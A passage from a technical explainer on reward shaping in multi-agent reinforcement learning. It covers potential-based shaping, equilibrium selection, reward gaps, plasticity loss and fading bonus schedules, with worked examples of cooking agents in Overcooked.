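This mistake is easy to miss because, at the start of the game, the last state's potential is discounted to 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%, of its value. But it counts almost in full for decisions in the last few steps. In practice, the correction adds a little noise to the training of a network that does not receive the time as an input, because the network cannot predict when the final deduction will come.

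### The best policy and the policy a learner finds

The theorem concerns which policy is best. It does not guarantee that an agent will learn faster or find that policy in the time available.

The effect of shaping on learning is clearest in Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action and adjusts it after each step. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives potential-based rewards with one that receives none but whose estimates start out higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both make the same updates, and they also behave alike under the usual ways of choosing actions. A potential therefore works like a first guess at the value of each state, and the quality of that guess determines whether shaping saves exploration or wastes it.

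Similar arithmetic applies to PPO, with the critic's prediction V in place of the table of estimates. Adding the shaped reward to the temporal-difference error gives

δₜ = rₜ + γ[V(sₜ₊₁) + Φ(sₜ₊₁)] − [V(sₜ) + Φ(sₜ)].

A new critic predicts values near zero, so the first onion in the pot produces a δ of almost 3, and the policy learns to put onions in pots. As the critic learns that later shaping rewards will take these points back, its prediction for each state falls by that state's Φ, and the potential cancels out of δ. If the cooks have delivered some soups by then, they can go on learning from the task reward. If not, they again have no signal. An event bonus, by contrast, keeps adding reward for as long as its weight is above zero. In the simplest form of REINFORCE, which credits each action with the whole return that follows it, potential-based shaping gives no help on average even at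 the start, because the shaping rewards from step t to the end always add up to −Φ(sₜ), whatever the agent does next.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that initial value estimates strongly affect how quickly an agent learns with shaping. They gave a Q-learning agent on a 25 × 25 grid a potential equal to the true value of each state, which makes the shaped value of an optimal action exactly zero and that of every other action negative. Agents whose estimates started at zero learned the route quickly, while those that started at 1 or −1 still had not learned it after 100,000 steps. If the estimates start too high, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try all of them repeatedly. If they start too low, the first action it tries looks better than the rest, even when it is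 a bad one.

The starting values of a neural network are hard to set, so Müller and Kudenko shifted the potential instead. Adding a constant c to the potential of every state except the last changes every shaped reward before the final step by (γ − 1)c. They chose c so that an uneventful step would leave the starting value unchanged. In a second grid experiment, they tried several shifts with each starting value. When the agent earned a reward only for reaching the goal, it learned the optimal route within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the starting value.

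The shift worked less reliably when the agent lost a point at every step. The shift then had to be large and negative, so setting the last potential to zero produced a large positive reward at the end of every episode, including those that ran out of time. Some of the five runs learned the route very quickly, while others kept returning to a spot where time had once run out. Reaching the goal was still the best policy, as the theorem guarantees, but those runs had not found it when training ended. The pattern was similar with neural networks. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and the agent loses a point at every step, the shift that cancelled this penalty gave the best results.

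They also describe a problem with gradual potentials. When Φ is positive, a step earns a negative shaped reward if it raises Φ by less than (1 − γ)/γ times its current value. In the kitchen example, a cook carrying a soup has Φ = 17, so the threshold is about 0.17. If the designer raised Φ by 0.1 for each tile closer to the serving counter, the cook would lose about 0.07 points for each step toward it. The cook would lose more by standing still, so the shaped reward ranks the two correctly, but a learner whose estimates start at zero will at first be discouraged from both.

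A poor potential is much safer than a poor bonus. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, trained a simulated robot arm with potentials learned from comparisons between pairs of images. In a door-opening experiment, they varied the share of comparisons that were correct. Agents learned faster when at least 60% were correct. When every comparison was wrong, agents did worse early on than those trained on the sparse reward alone, but they still learned to open the door and eventually overtook them, possibly because the misplaced rewards made them explore more. Adding learned scores directly to the task reward, rather than using them as a potential, hindered learning in three of five other tasks. In one of these, pressing a button, even a reward designed by people led to worse final behaviour than the learned potential.

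### Potentials that change or depend on actions

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that a designer can safely revise the potential during training. The shaping terms still cancel as long as the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the amount added when it arrived, even if the designer has since changed that state's potential.

Advice about actions is harder to express as a potential. "With an onion in hand, go to the pot" calls for a potential Φ(s, a), which subtracts different amounts from the value estimates of different actions, so the learner has to correct for it when choosing between its final estimates. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the later attempts to include such advice. A 2015 method converted any shaped reward into a potential that depends on the state,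 the action and the time, but researchers showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the best policy. The 2022 researchers proposed fading out the shaped reward during training. *MARS-RA* (2026), a method for assigning credit in teams of embodied agents, still cites the 2015 method as a safe way to include arbitrary rewards, though MARS-RA's own potential depends only on state and time.

Forbes and colleagues keep separate estimates of the task return and the shaped return. They adjust the shaped reward only when it would make a worse action look better, or a good action look worse. They tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare, using a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens as the shaped reward. The best version scored higher than the bonus alone. A potential-based method that subtracts the whole bonus on the last step never scored, because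 the deduction grows with the length of the game. At γ = 0.99, a one-point bonus at the start of a 400-step game leads to a deduction of 55 points at the end. The new method avoids this deduction, but its guarantee assumes accurate value estimates, which a learner doesn't have early in training.

### Equilibria instead of a best policy

When two agents learn together, neither has a single best policy, because what is best for one depends on what the other does. The usual substitute is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies where neither agent could raise its own return by changing only its own policy. In a ring-shaped kitchen, two cooks can be in equilibrium when both walk clockwise or when both walk anticlockwise.

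In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the guarantee to equilibria. They held one agent's policy fixed, which leaves the other with an ordinary one-learner problem. The telescoping sum subtracts the same amount from the return of every policy the other agent could choose, so its best reply stays the same. This is true of each agent, so shaping doesn't change the set of equilibria, whether one agent or both receive shaped rewards. Lu and colleagues proved that each agent can have its own potential. They also proved that any other form of shaping changes the equilibria of some game.

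The potential has to depend on the state, not on what the other agent does or earns. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Replacing each player's reward with the sum of both rewards makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium, which may be welcome but changes the game being played.

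Devlin and Kudenko tested the theory on a short coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, where both agents earn 9 points, and a risky branch, where both earn 10 if they pick the same one of two actions and lose 10 if they don't. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action in the risky branch. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better by choosing the safe branch.

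Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of Q-learners 100 times under each condition. Without shaping, the agents learned to earn the full 10 points in 72% of runs. With a potential that favoured matching, they did so in every run. With a potential that scored the mismatch highest, they never did, but they learned to take the safe branch, which was an equilibrium even without shaping, rather than the mismatch. The agents learned the mismatch only when Devlin and Kudenko gave them a plain bonus for reaching it and never took it back.

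The rule about the last state also applies to teams. Grześ used the same game to show that the mismatch becomes a new equilibrium if the game ends there and that state keeps a large enough potential.

### Passing onions or working alone

A simpler game shows how shaping can keep every equilibrium and still change the outcome. Two cooks share a kitchen like Counter Circuit, and each either works with onions passed across the counter or carries its own onions around it. The table lists soups per game, which are invented numbers and count equally for both cooks.

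| | Partner passes onions | Partner works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Cook passes onions** | 8 | 3 |
| **Cook works alone** | 3 | 5 |

The score is 8 if both cooks pass onions and 5 if both work alone. In either case, if only one cook switches, the score falls to 3. Both arrangements are therefore equilibria, although passing onions produces three more soups.

Which one the cooks learn depends on how often they pass onions at first. Suppose the partner passes onions with probability q. Passing then yields 8q + 3(1 − q) soups on average, and working alone yields 3q + 5(1 − q), so passing is better only if q is above 2/7, or about 29%. Two beginners who each pass onions 20% of the time will both learn to work alone.

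Each cook now gets a potential that is one soup higher while the cook is in position at the shared counter and returns to zero by the end of the game. Over a whole game the shaped rewards cancel, so the table does not change. Early in training, however, the critics have not yet learned that the bonus is later subtracted, so passing looks better by one soup. This lowers the threshold to 1/7, or about 14%, and the two beginners start passing more often. If both pass more than 29% of the time before the critics learn about the subtraction, the task reward alone will lead them to the better equilibrium. Otherwise, they will gradually return to working alone.

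A potential that favours carrying onions around the counter instead raises the threshold to 3/7, or about 43%. A pair that starts at 35% may then learn to work alone, although without shaping it would have learned to pass onions.

A bonus that the cooks keep can remove an equilibrium. If each cook received the equivalent of six soups for working alone, a cook whose partner passes onions would get 3 + 6 = 9 by working alone and only 8 by passing. Passing onions together would then no longer be an equilibrium, and further training would not change that.

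The starting point matters in larger experiments too. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) studied the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can play safe by hunting a hare. They started agents from a 21 × 21 grid of initial policies, and ordinary policy-gradient learning led to cooperation from only 27.0% of them. The share rose to 42.6% when they kept the rewards the same but changed the learning rule so that each agent took into account how its behaviour would affect what its partner learned next.

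This correction has the same aim as a well-chosen potential but lacks its guarantee. It does not vanish at an equilibrium, so agents that keep using it can settle slightly away from any equilibrium of the original game. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore fade it out once the agents are heading towards cooperation. Their strongest evidence comes from small games such as this one. They describe their results with neural networks, including tests in Overcooked, as preliminary and noisier.

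Some designers use potentials to choose between equilibria. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wanted simulated football teams to play in ways that make sense to people. Their potential uses a model trained on images and captions to measure how closely a picture of the pitch matches a sentence such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". They report a higher win rate and more recognisable tactics. The same approach could in principle steer cooks towards habits that human partners expect, if those habits already belong to an equilibrium of the game.

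### A fixed partner is part of the kitchen

An agent that trains with a fixed human model is again a single learner, because the model's moves are part of the agent's environment. The original theorem therefore applies, so the best policy under potential-based rewards is also the best policy for delivering soups with that model.

The guarantee covers only the partner the agent trains with. Suppose the model in the onion game passes onions 20% of the time. The best policy with this model is to work alone, which yields 4.6 soups on average, compared with 4.0 for passing. Shaping does not change which policy is best with the model. But if the agent learns to work alone and then plays with a person who passes onions 60% of the time, it gets 3.8 soups, although passing would yield 6.0.

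The guarantee also does not help an agent that stops at a local optimum, as Carroll and colleagues' agents did when they let the clone they trained with make the soup. They had not found the best policy for that partner, and a potential might have made it easier or harder to find.

A designer can widen the guarantee by drawing the partner at random from a set of models at the start of each game. This is still a one-learner problem, and the best policy is the one that does best on average over the set. The guarantee still doesn't cover a person who plays unlike any of the models.

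## The gap between shaped and sparse rewards early in training

Early in training, a pair of agents in the kitchen earns bonuses long before it delivers any soup, so its shaped return is far higher than its sparse return. Hao, Nakisa and colleagues (2024) suggested that this *reward gap* can hold an agent back. Their paper first appeared under the name *IReCa* and later became *BCR-DRL*. An agent that earns many stage rewards (their term for shaped rewards) and very few sparse ones, they suggested, may settle into redundant steps that earn more bonuses but deliver no more soup.

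They offered this as one of three possible causes of their results in Cramped Room, along with cooks bumping into each other and cooks waiting for each other. *BCR-DRL* (2025), the version that appeared at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, seems to have dropped the idea and lists the obstacles as sparse rewards and unpredictable human behaviour. But designers still need to know whether to worry about a large gap, because almost any training run with event bonuses starts with one.

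### What a gap of 22 to 1 contains

Suppose two beginners play twenty games in a kitchen with one pot and deliver one soup in total. The counts in the table are invented but possible, and the bonuses are the usual 3, 3 and 5 points.

| Event | Count | Shaped points | Points that went into the delivered soup | Remaining points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onion into the pot | 75 | 225 | 9 | 216 |
| Dish taken | 55 | 165 | 3 | 162 |
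| Soup lifted out | 10 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Total | | 440 | 17 | 423 |

The delivery earned 20 points, so the pair collected 22 shaped points for each sparse point. A pair that wastes nothing collects 17 shaped points for every 20 sparse points, a ratio of 0.85, so its gap is negative. Any excess over 0.85 comes from bonuses that led to no delivery, and here those bonuses total 423 points.

Most of those 423 points came from steps that a soup needs. The cooks lifted out nine soups that they never delivered, and the onions, dishes and lifting for these account for 153 points. Another 45 onions, worth 135 points, were still in pots when the games ended. The remaining 135 points, about a third of the excess, came from 45 dish pickups that served no purpose.

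If the cooks learned to carry those nine soups to the serving counter and changed nothing else, they would earn 200 sparse points instead of 20. The ratio would fall from 22 to 2.2, even though they would make as many needless pickups as before. A large gap early in training mostly shows that the cooks haven't learned to deliver soups.

A pair can also waste actions even when the gap is small. For example, a practised pair that makes one needless dish pickup with each soup earns 20 shaped and 20 sparse points per soup, so its gap is zero.

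Fading the bonuses makes the gap even harder to interpret. If a researcher plots the rewards the agent actually receives, the beginners' ratio falls from 22 to 11 when the weight on the bonuses reaches one half, even if the cooks' behavior hasn't changed. Counting events avoids this problem because the counts, such as the number of dish pickups per delivered soup, don't depend on the weight.

### When more bonus means less soup

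Shaping is meant to create a gap early in training, because inexperienced agents earn almost nothing from the task itself. The size of the gap doesn't itself guide learning, because PPO doesn't compare the shaped total with the sparse one. Suppose a designer added 1 point to the shaped reward on every step of a 400-step game, whatever the cooks did. The gap would grow by 400 points per game, but every policy would gain the same amount. Once the critic had learned to predict the extra points, the advantages would be the same as before.

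Shaped rewards can trap an agent only when an action that earns a larger bonus also leads to less progress on the task. Putting an onion into an empty pot creates no such conflict, but picking up a dish that isn't needed may.

Hao and colleagues' settings limit how long such a conflict can last. In the 2024 version, the weight on the stage reward falls by 4 × 10⁻⁶ at every step. An epoch is five games of 400 steps, or 2,000 steps, so the weight falls by 0.008 per epoch and reaches zero after 250,000 steps, at about epoch 125. Training continues to epoch 400, so a redundant step earns no event bonus for more than two thirds of the run. A trap could persist through that period only if agents kept taking redundant steps without the bonus that first encouraged them.

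For a practised pair, the conflict would end even earlier. If the pair makes a soup every 40 steps and an extra dish pickup takes 2 steps, then at weight w the pickup adds 3w points, while the delay loses 2 × (20 + 17w)/40, or 1 + 0.85w. The pickup is a net gain as long as w is above about 0.47, which is until epoch 67. By epoch 125, each extra pickup loses the pair 1 point.

An agent may still take a long time to drop the habit. The bonus came at the moment of the pickup, but the loss comes perhaps 30 steps later, when a delivery is made two steps later than it could have been. Random variation in the partner's moves easily hides a delay that small. The habit is therefore easier to learn than to unlearn, although the net gain at the start (1.15 points) and the loss at the end (1 point) are nearly equal.

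A cook that picks up extra dishes only when it would otherwise be waiting has no incentive to stop, but the habit doesn't lower the score unless the cook gets in its partner's way, as it might in Cramped Room.

Fading the bonuses more slowly would give agents more time to form bad habits. When Carroll and colleagues trained agents by self-play in the same kitchen, they faded their bonuses over 2.5 million steps, ten times as many as Hao and colleagues used.

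There is a little direct evidence that the problem is temporary. *Overcooked Project*, a set of slides about training a pair of cooks with added bonuses, describes early reward hacking as "transient" because the pair eventually learned that delivering soup gave the most reward. This is only a brief remark, but it matches what we would expect from the arithmetic when bonuses give less reward per step than soup does.

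### Primacy bias and networks that stop learning

The hypothesis holds only if something keeps the agent repeating its early habits after the bonuses end. The best-known candidate is *primacy bias*, which *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer et al., 2022) defines as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning.

They demonstrated it with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. The learning method, soft actor-critic (SAC), stores past experience in a *replay buffer* and trains on it repeatedly. After the robot's first 100 steps, they updated the network 100,000 times on those steps alone, then let training continue as normal. The robot still had not recovered after nearly a million further steps.

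In a second experiment, a SAC agent trained with nine updates per step instead of the usual one performed poorly. A new agent with fresh weights, trained on the first agent's recorded experience, quickly approached the best possible performance. This showed that the first agent had collected good enough data, but its network had lost the ability to learn from it.

Nikishin and colleagues addressed this by periodically resetting some or all of the network's layers while keeping the replay buffer. Across a set of simulated control tasks, this raised SAC's average score over the middle half of results from 501 to 656. The resets helped more when the agent trained more often on each piece of experience, and at 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's performance.

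This evidence doesn't carry over directly to the kitchen. PPO discards each batch of games after use, so early games cannot keep crowding out later ones. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied the replay buffer at intervals, performance dropped sharply, so their resets can't simply be copied in PPO. The robot also had the right reward from the start. Its trouble came from training too much on too little data, which can happen with or without bonuses. (A replay buffer would bring an extra difficulty for shaping, since old experiences would keep their bonuses at full weight unless the program recalculated them.)

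But PPO has a related weakness called *plasticity loss*, in which a network that has already trained on one task learns the next less well than a new network would. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents to collect blue jewels and avoid red ones in small mazes, in rounds of 100 mazes each. Between rounds, they either shuffled the pixels in the agent's view or replaced the mazes with new ones.

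In both cases, agents that kept their weights from round to round did worse than agents whose weights Juliani and Ash reset completely before each round. This is surprising for the new mazes, because they came from the same distribution as the old ones and the earlier training should have helped. In a third version, which added new mazes to the old ones, the earlier training helped on the training mazes, but the agents did worse on mazes they had not seen.

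Resetting only the last layer, which had worked for some of Nikishin and colleagues' agents, failed in all three versions. Methods that kept the weights small or close to their starting values worked better. Agents whose weights had grown large tended to lose the most, although Juliani and Ash note that this correlation does not establish a cause.

Fading out a bonus is a milder change than either of theirs. The kitchen looks the same throughout, most of the useful steps stay useful, and the reward changes by less than 1% per epoch. Plasticity loss could slow the agent's adjustment, but we can't infer by how much from experiments with shuffled pixels. The standard check, comparing the agent with a freshly reset one, doesn't work here either, because a new network that started after epoch 125 would have only the sparse reward to learn from and might never deliver a soup.

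### How a good action becomes too rare to learn from

A simpler mechanism fits the kitchen better, and it needs no damage to the network. The policy gives each action a score θ, and the *softmax* formula turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = e^θ(a) / Σ e^θ(b),

where the sum runs over all the actions b. In the simplest policy-gradient method, for a decision in a single situation, each update changes an action's score in proportion to π(a) × A(a), its probability times its advantage. An action that the agent rarely takes therefore improves slowly, even if it is the best one available.

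In this small example, a cook holding a soup has developed a habit of putting it down and fetching another dish. The cook has only three choices, and the points each one leads to are invented.

| Choice | Probability | Expected points | Advantage | Change in score (probability × advantage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the soup | 1% | 10 | +2.7 | +0.027 |
| Put it down and fetch a dish | 90% | 8 | +0.7 | +0.630 |
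| Stand still | 9% | 0 | −7.3 | −0.657 |

The average is 7.3 points. Delivering is the best choice and has the highest advantage, but the update raises the score for fetching a dish 23 times as much as the score for delivering, so delivering becomes less probable. Fetching a dish beats the average only because the cook sometimes stands still. As standing still becomes rarer, nearly all of the probability it loses goes to fetching a dish, which was already common.

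In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) describe a problem they call self-trapping. They write that a softmax policy converges on the best action in the long run, but can be exponentially slow to leave the neighbourhood of a "corner", where it almost always takes one inferior action.

The reason is easy to see once the cook has stopped standing still and only two choices remain. Let ε be the small probability of delivering, Δ the number of points by which delivering is better, and η the learning rate. The difference between the two scores grows by about 2ηΔε per update. A given change in that difference alters ε in proportion to ε itself, so ε grows by about 2ηΔε² per update. Getting away from the corner then takes about

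1/(2ηΔε)

updates, counting from the starting value of ε. A cook that delivers 0.1% of the time needs ten times as many updates as one that delivers 1% of the time. Since ε shrinks exponentially as the gap between the two scores widens, the time to escape grows exponentially with that gap.

A bad starting point can greatly delay learning. In a simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a policy that started badly spent about 8 million iterations near an inferior deterministic one. Fading out a shaping bonus also changes the task, and *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) reports that softmax policies can be slow to respond when the task changes, even if the learner knows the exact gradient.

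More precisely, the hypothesis is that how quickly an agent recovers depends on how improbable the useful action has become by the time the bonuses stop favouring the alternative. An agent might earn 22 shaped points for every sparse one but still deliver soup half the time it is holding one, and it would recover quickly. Another might have a small gap between shaped and sparse rewards but almost never try a better route to the pot, and it would recover slowly.

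These results come from problems with one decision, and PPO differs from the simple method in several ways. It usually rescales the advantages in each batch, and it trains a network whose weights affect many situations at once, so a cook that learns to deliver from one spot also becomes more likely to deliver from the next. Carroll and colleagues set PPO's limit on each update at about 5%, so an action needs about 80 updates to rise from a probability of 1% to 50%, however large its advantage. If each of Hao and colleagues' epochs supplied one such update, the 275 epochs after the fade would be more than enough, and the limit alone would not keep an agent trapped. But an action whose probability had fallen far below 1% might be too rare to appear in a batch.

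To avoid the trap, Mei and Osband multiply each term of the update by a factor that depends on the advantage times the *surprisal*, −log π(a). Surprisal is large for rare actions, so a rare action that turns out well counts for more. They proved that in a limiting case of their method, the trap disappears near any inferior corner when the problem has a single state. The proof doesn't cover networks that share weights between situations, and they found a counterexample for such networks. In a test on recognising handwritten digits, however, a network of this kind still recovered from bad starting points faster than it did with the ordinary method.

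In robots, vanishing exploration is linked to poor learning in a different way. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, write that researchers disagree about what causes plasticity loss and that most proposed causes have counterexamples. They studied PPO agents that choose an action, such as a joint movement, by drawing a number from a bell curve with spread σ. Training tends to narrow this curve. They proved that, under mild conditions, the gradient then grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the sharpest curvature of the training objective in proportion to 1/σ². Steps that were safe earlier in training become too large, and learning becomes unstable.

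A cook in Overcooked chooses from six discrete actions, so this proof doesn't apply. A softmax policy has almost the opposite problem, because the learning signal for a neglected action shrinks towards zero. Both problems start when a policy stops trying alternatives. Grieco and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a stronger reward for varied behaviour helped agents adapt after the task changed, and Hao and colleagues' remedy relies on a similar reward.

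### Paying the agent for unlikely actions

Hao and colleagues add two *intrinsic rewards*, which the learning program calculates itself instead of receiving them from the game. In outline, the agent trains on

r(training) = w₁ · r(game) + w₂ · r(self) + w₃ · r(human),

where r(game) contains the sparse and stage rewards, and the weights change during training.

The self-motivated reward is the surprisal of the agent's own action:

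r(self) = −log π(a | s).

With natural logarithms, an action that the agent takes 1% of the time earns 4.6 points and one that it takes 95% of the time earns 0.05. Unlike with an unguarded dish bonus, the agent can't keep collecting this reward by endlessly repeating the same few actions, because an action earns less as it becomes more probable. The human-motivated reward also uses a logarithm but takes the partner's behaviour into account. In simulation the partner is a stand-in for a person, so how informative this reward is depends on how closely the stand-in behaves like one.

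Hao and colleagues contrast their approach with the *entropy bonus* that PPO programs commonly include. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and its definition is

H(π) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s).

The entropy of the agent's policy is the sum, over all actions, of each action's surprisal multiplied by its probability. This equals the average of the new reward, r(self), when the agent follows that policy.

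It also changes the policy in the same direction. The gradient of the entropy is

∇H = −Σ ∇π(a | s) log π(a | s) − Σ ∇π(a | s).

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero and the last sum vanishes. The remaining term equals the average of ∇log π(a | s) × [−log π(a | s)], which is the ordinary policy-gradient update with surprisal as the reward. For the current action, an entropy bonus with the same weight gives the same update on average but with less noise, because the program can sum over all six actions exactly instead of relying on the one the agent took.

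Surprisal that enters the reward also enters the return, so the agent learns to seek out situations in which it will later act unpredictably, whereas the usual entropy bonus only makes the policy more varied in situations the agent already reaches. This idea was not new in 2024, since SAC had long included entropy in its return. Showing that r(self) adds something would require comparing it with a baseline that has a well-tuned entropy bonus. Carroll and colleagues' PPO already used an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.1.

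At full weight, a surprisal reward would make random play better than cooking. A cook that picks among its six actions at random earns log 6, or about 1.79 points, per step, which comes to 717 points over a 400-step game. A pair that delivers ten soups earns 370 points, including bonuses. The intrinsic rewards therefore have to start small or fade as well. Otherwise, they create their own gap between the agent's total reward and the task reward.

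This is the purpose of the *context-aware weights*, which respond to how the rewards develop during training and are meant to shift the agent from exploring to exploiting what it has learned. The ratio of stage reward to sparse reward has to fall in a pair that learns well, although Hao and colleagues write in explaining the weights that it should stay constant. For the beginners in the first table, the ratio starts at 22, drops to 2.2 when they learn to deliver, and approaches 0.85 as they stop wasting steps. A constant ratio of 22 would mean that they had learned nothing. Fading the stage reward also pushes the ratio to zero by epoch 125, whatever the cooks do.

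Another problem with the 2024 formula for the weights is that it gives less weight to a rising reward, contrary to its stated aim. If sparse rewards begin to rise because the agent has started to deliver soup, the formula reduces their weight just as they become most informative. This could be an error in the written formula that isn't in the program. If the program has the same error, the improvement in the results must come from something other than the mechanism Hao and colleagues describe.

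### Twenty per cent more soup

Hao and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked in 18 runs of 400 epochs. Both versions of the paper report about 20% more reward than the best earlier methods. The 2025 version specifies that this is the cumulative sparse reward, so the agents were delivering more soup and not just collecting more bonuses.

The two versions differ more on training time. The 2024 version reports a saving of about 67%, so the new agents needed a third of the training. The 2025 version reports an improvement of about 38% in *sample efficiency*, the amount learned from a given amount of play. If this means 38% less play, the agents needed 62% as much as before. If it means 38% more learning from each game, they needed 1/1.38, or about 72%. Either way, the claimed saving is much smaller than in the 2024 version. The 2025 figure is the better one to use because that version was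 peer reviewed.

The earlier figure would also have an odd consequence for the reward-gap hypothesis. If the older method converges before epoch 375, a method that takes a third of the time converges before epoch 125. The new agents would then have reached their final level while the game was still giving stage rewards, so those rewards could not have trapped them much, even though the settings for fading the rewards were unchanged.

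The improvement doesn't show that the gap held the other agents back. An agent that tries more unusual actions may stop fetching needless dishes, but it may also find a way around a partner who blocks the path, or learn sooner that soups go to the serving counter. The last two changes would address collisions, waiting and inexperience, and any of the three could raise the score.

### Changing the gap without changing the incentives

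To find out whether the gap matters, an experimenter would have to change it separately from the incentive to repeat steps. The point-per-step reward widens the gap without favouring any action. A limit on the bonuses removes the incentive without changing the gap. If the cooks can earn at most 17 bonus points between deliveries, they still get guidance towards their first soup, but they gain nothing by fetching extra dishes or leaving finished soups on the counter. Training with and without each change gives four conditions.

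| Bonuses | Extra payment | Early gap | Can redundant steps earn more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | None | Large | Yes |
| Usual | 1 point per step | Very large | Yes |
| At most 17 points per delivery | None | Small | No |
| At most 17 points per delivery | 1 point per step | Very large | No |

If a large gap is harmful in itself, agents that receive the extra point per step should deliver less soup than agents that don't. If the harm comes from redundant steps, the limit on bonuses should help and the extra point should make no difference. The experimenter would need to start the critic's predictions near 100 in the conditions with the extra point, since 1 point per step adds up to about 100 when discounted at γ = 0.99. Otherwise, a slow start might only reflect the time the critic takes to learn a large constant.

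All four groups should fade the bonuses on the same schedule. The most informative period begins when the bonus weight reaches zero. From then on, the experimenter can count needless dish pickups per soup and record how often a cook holding a soup delivers it. If the pickups disappear within a few epochs, there was no lasting trap. If they persist, the experimenter can continue training two copies of the agent, one with a stronger entropy bonus and one with the surprisal reward. This would test whether more exploration frees the agent, and whether Hao and colleagues' version does so better than the standard one.

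Running the same conditions in Asymmetric Advantages would help distinguish between the two explanations, because the cooks there cannot collide and neither has to wait for the other. If limiting bonuses raised scores in Cramped Room but not in Asymmetric Advantages, the redundant steps were probably lowering scores by putting one cook in the other's way.

*CooT* (2025) includes a simpler comparison that leaves out the shaped reward. It takes HSP and MEP, two established methods for training an agent with a varied group of partners, and adds versions that use only the sparse reward throughout training. This measures how much the methods' performance depends on shaping as a whole. It cannot isolate the effect of the gap between the shaped and sparse rewards, because removing the bonuses removes their guidance as well as any incentive to repeat steps.

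## Fading the shaped reward out, or doing without it

If a designer is not sure that a bonus is harmless, the simplest precaution is to fade it out before training ends. Carroll and colleagues did this in 2019, and researchers who train cooking agents still do. In October 2026, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* used the same kind of fading bonus in Burrito, a related cooking game in which the cooks also wash dishes and deal with hazards.

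### A straight line to zero

The usual schedule is

r(training) = r(sparse) + w(t) · r(shaped), with w(t) = max(0, 1 − t/H).

Here t is the number of training steps so far, and H, the *shaping horizon*, is the step at which the bonuses end. With the usual bonuses, a soup earns the team 37 points at the start of training, 28.5 halfway to the horizon, and 20 from the horizon on.

After the horizon, the agent trains on the task reward alone, so the bonuses don't need the potential-based form, which keeps the best policy the same throughout training. But the schedule guarantees only that the final objective is correct. The agent still has to improve the policy it has learned by the horizon through trial and error.

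Before the horizon, the best policy can change as the weight falls. A loop that earns a bonus b every k steps beats a task that earns R + wB every T steps as long as

w > R/(bT/k − B),

provided the loop earns more bonus per step than the task does. Take the unguarded dish bonus, which pays 3 points every 2 steps. For a pair that needs 40 steps per soup, the loop stops paying at the weight of 0.47 worked out earlier. For a pair that needs 100 steps, it stops at 0.15, and for a pair that makes one soup per 400-step game, at 0.03. With a horizon of 5 million steps, these weights come at about 2.7, 4.2 and 4.8 million steps. The less skilled the cooks are, the less time they have between the end of the false incentive and the end of the guidance.

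A pair that has never delivered a soup has no such interval. All of its reward comes from bonuses, so halving their weight halves every advantage, but PPO usually rescales the advantages, which cancels the halving. The pair's training updates therefore stay much the same until the weight reaches zero and the signal disappears, as if the bonuses had been stopped suddenly.

A faded bonus can also decide which equilibrium the cooks end up in, even though the final rewards are the same whichever bonus was used. In the earlier onion-passing game, a bonus equivalent to six soups for working alone removed the better equilibrium. If that bonus fades, passing onions together becomes an equilibrium again once the bonus's weight drops below 5/6, but by then the cooks may hardly ever pass. If each passes 5% of the time when the bonus ends, below the 29% that makes passing worthwhile, they will stay at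 5 soups per game. A fading bonus equivalent to three soups for passing onions would have led them to 8 soups per game.

Shcherbinin and colleagues fade out a correction to the learning rule rather than a reward. They prove that learning then converges to the intended equilibrium under the same condition, that the agents are already in the region from which ordinary learning leads there. Fading preserved the correction's gains in the Stag Hunt, where 31.25% of 80 runs ended in cooperation without the correction, 41.25% with it left on and 42.5% with it faded out.

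### How long the bonuses last

Carroll and colleagues chose different horizons for different kitchens and training methods. When an agent trained with the clone of human play, they usually faded both the bonuses and, at the same time, the share of games it played with a copy of itself. The table gives their settings in millions of steps. The last column, the weight left on the bonuses when the clone first appears, is calculated from the others.

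| Kitchen | Horizon in self-play | Horizon when training with the clone | Switch from copy to clone | Bonus weight when the clone appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 3 | 0.50 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 2.5 | 6 | 1 to 7 | 0.83 |
| Coordination Ring | 3.5 | 5 | 2 to 6 | 0.60 |
| Forced Coordination | 2.5 | 4 | Clone from the start | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit | 2.5 | 4 | 1 to 4 | 0.75 |

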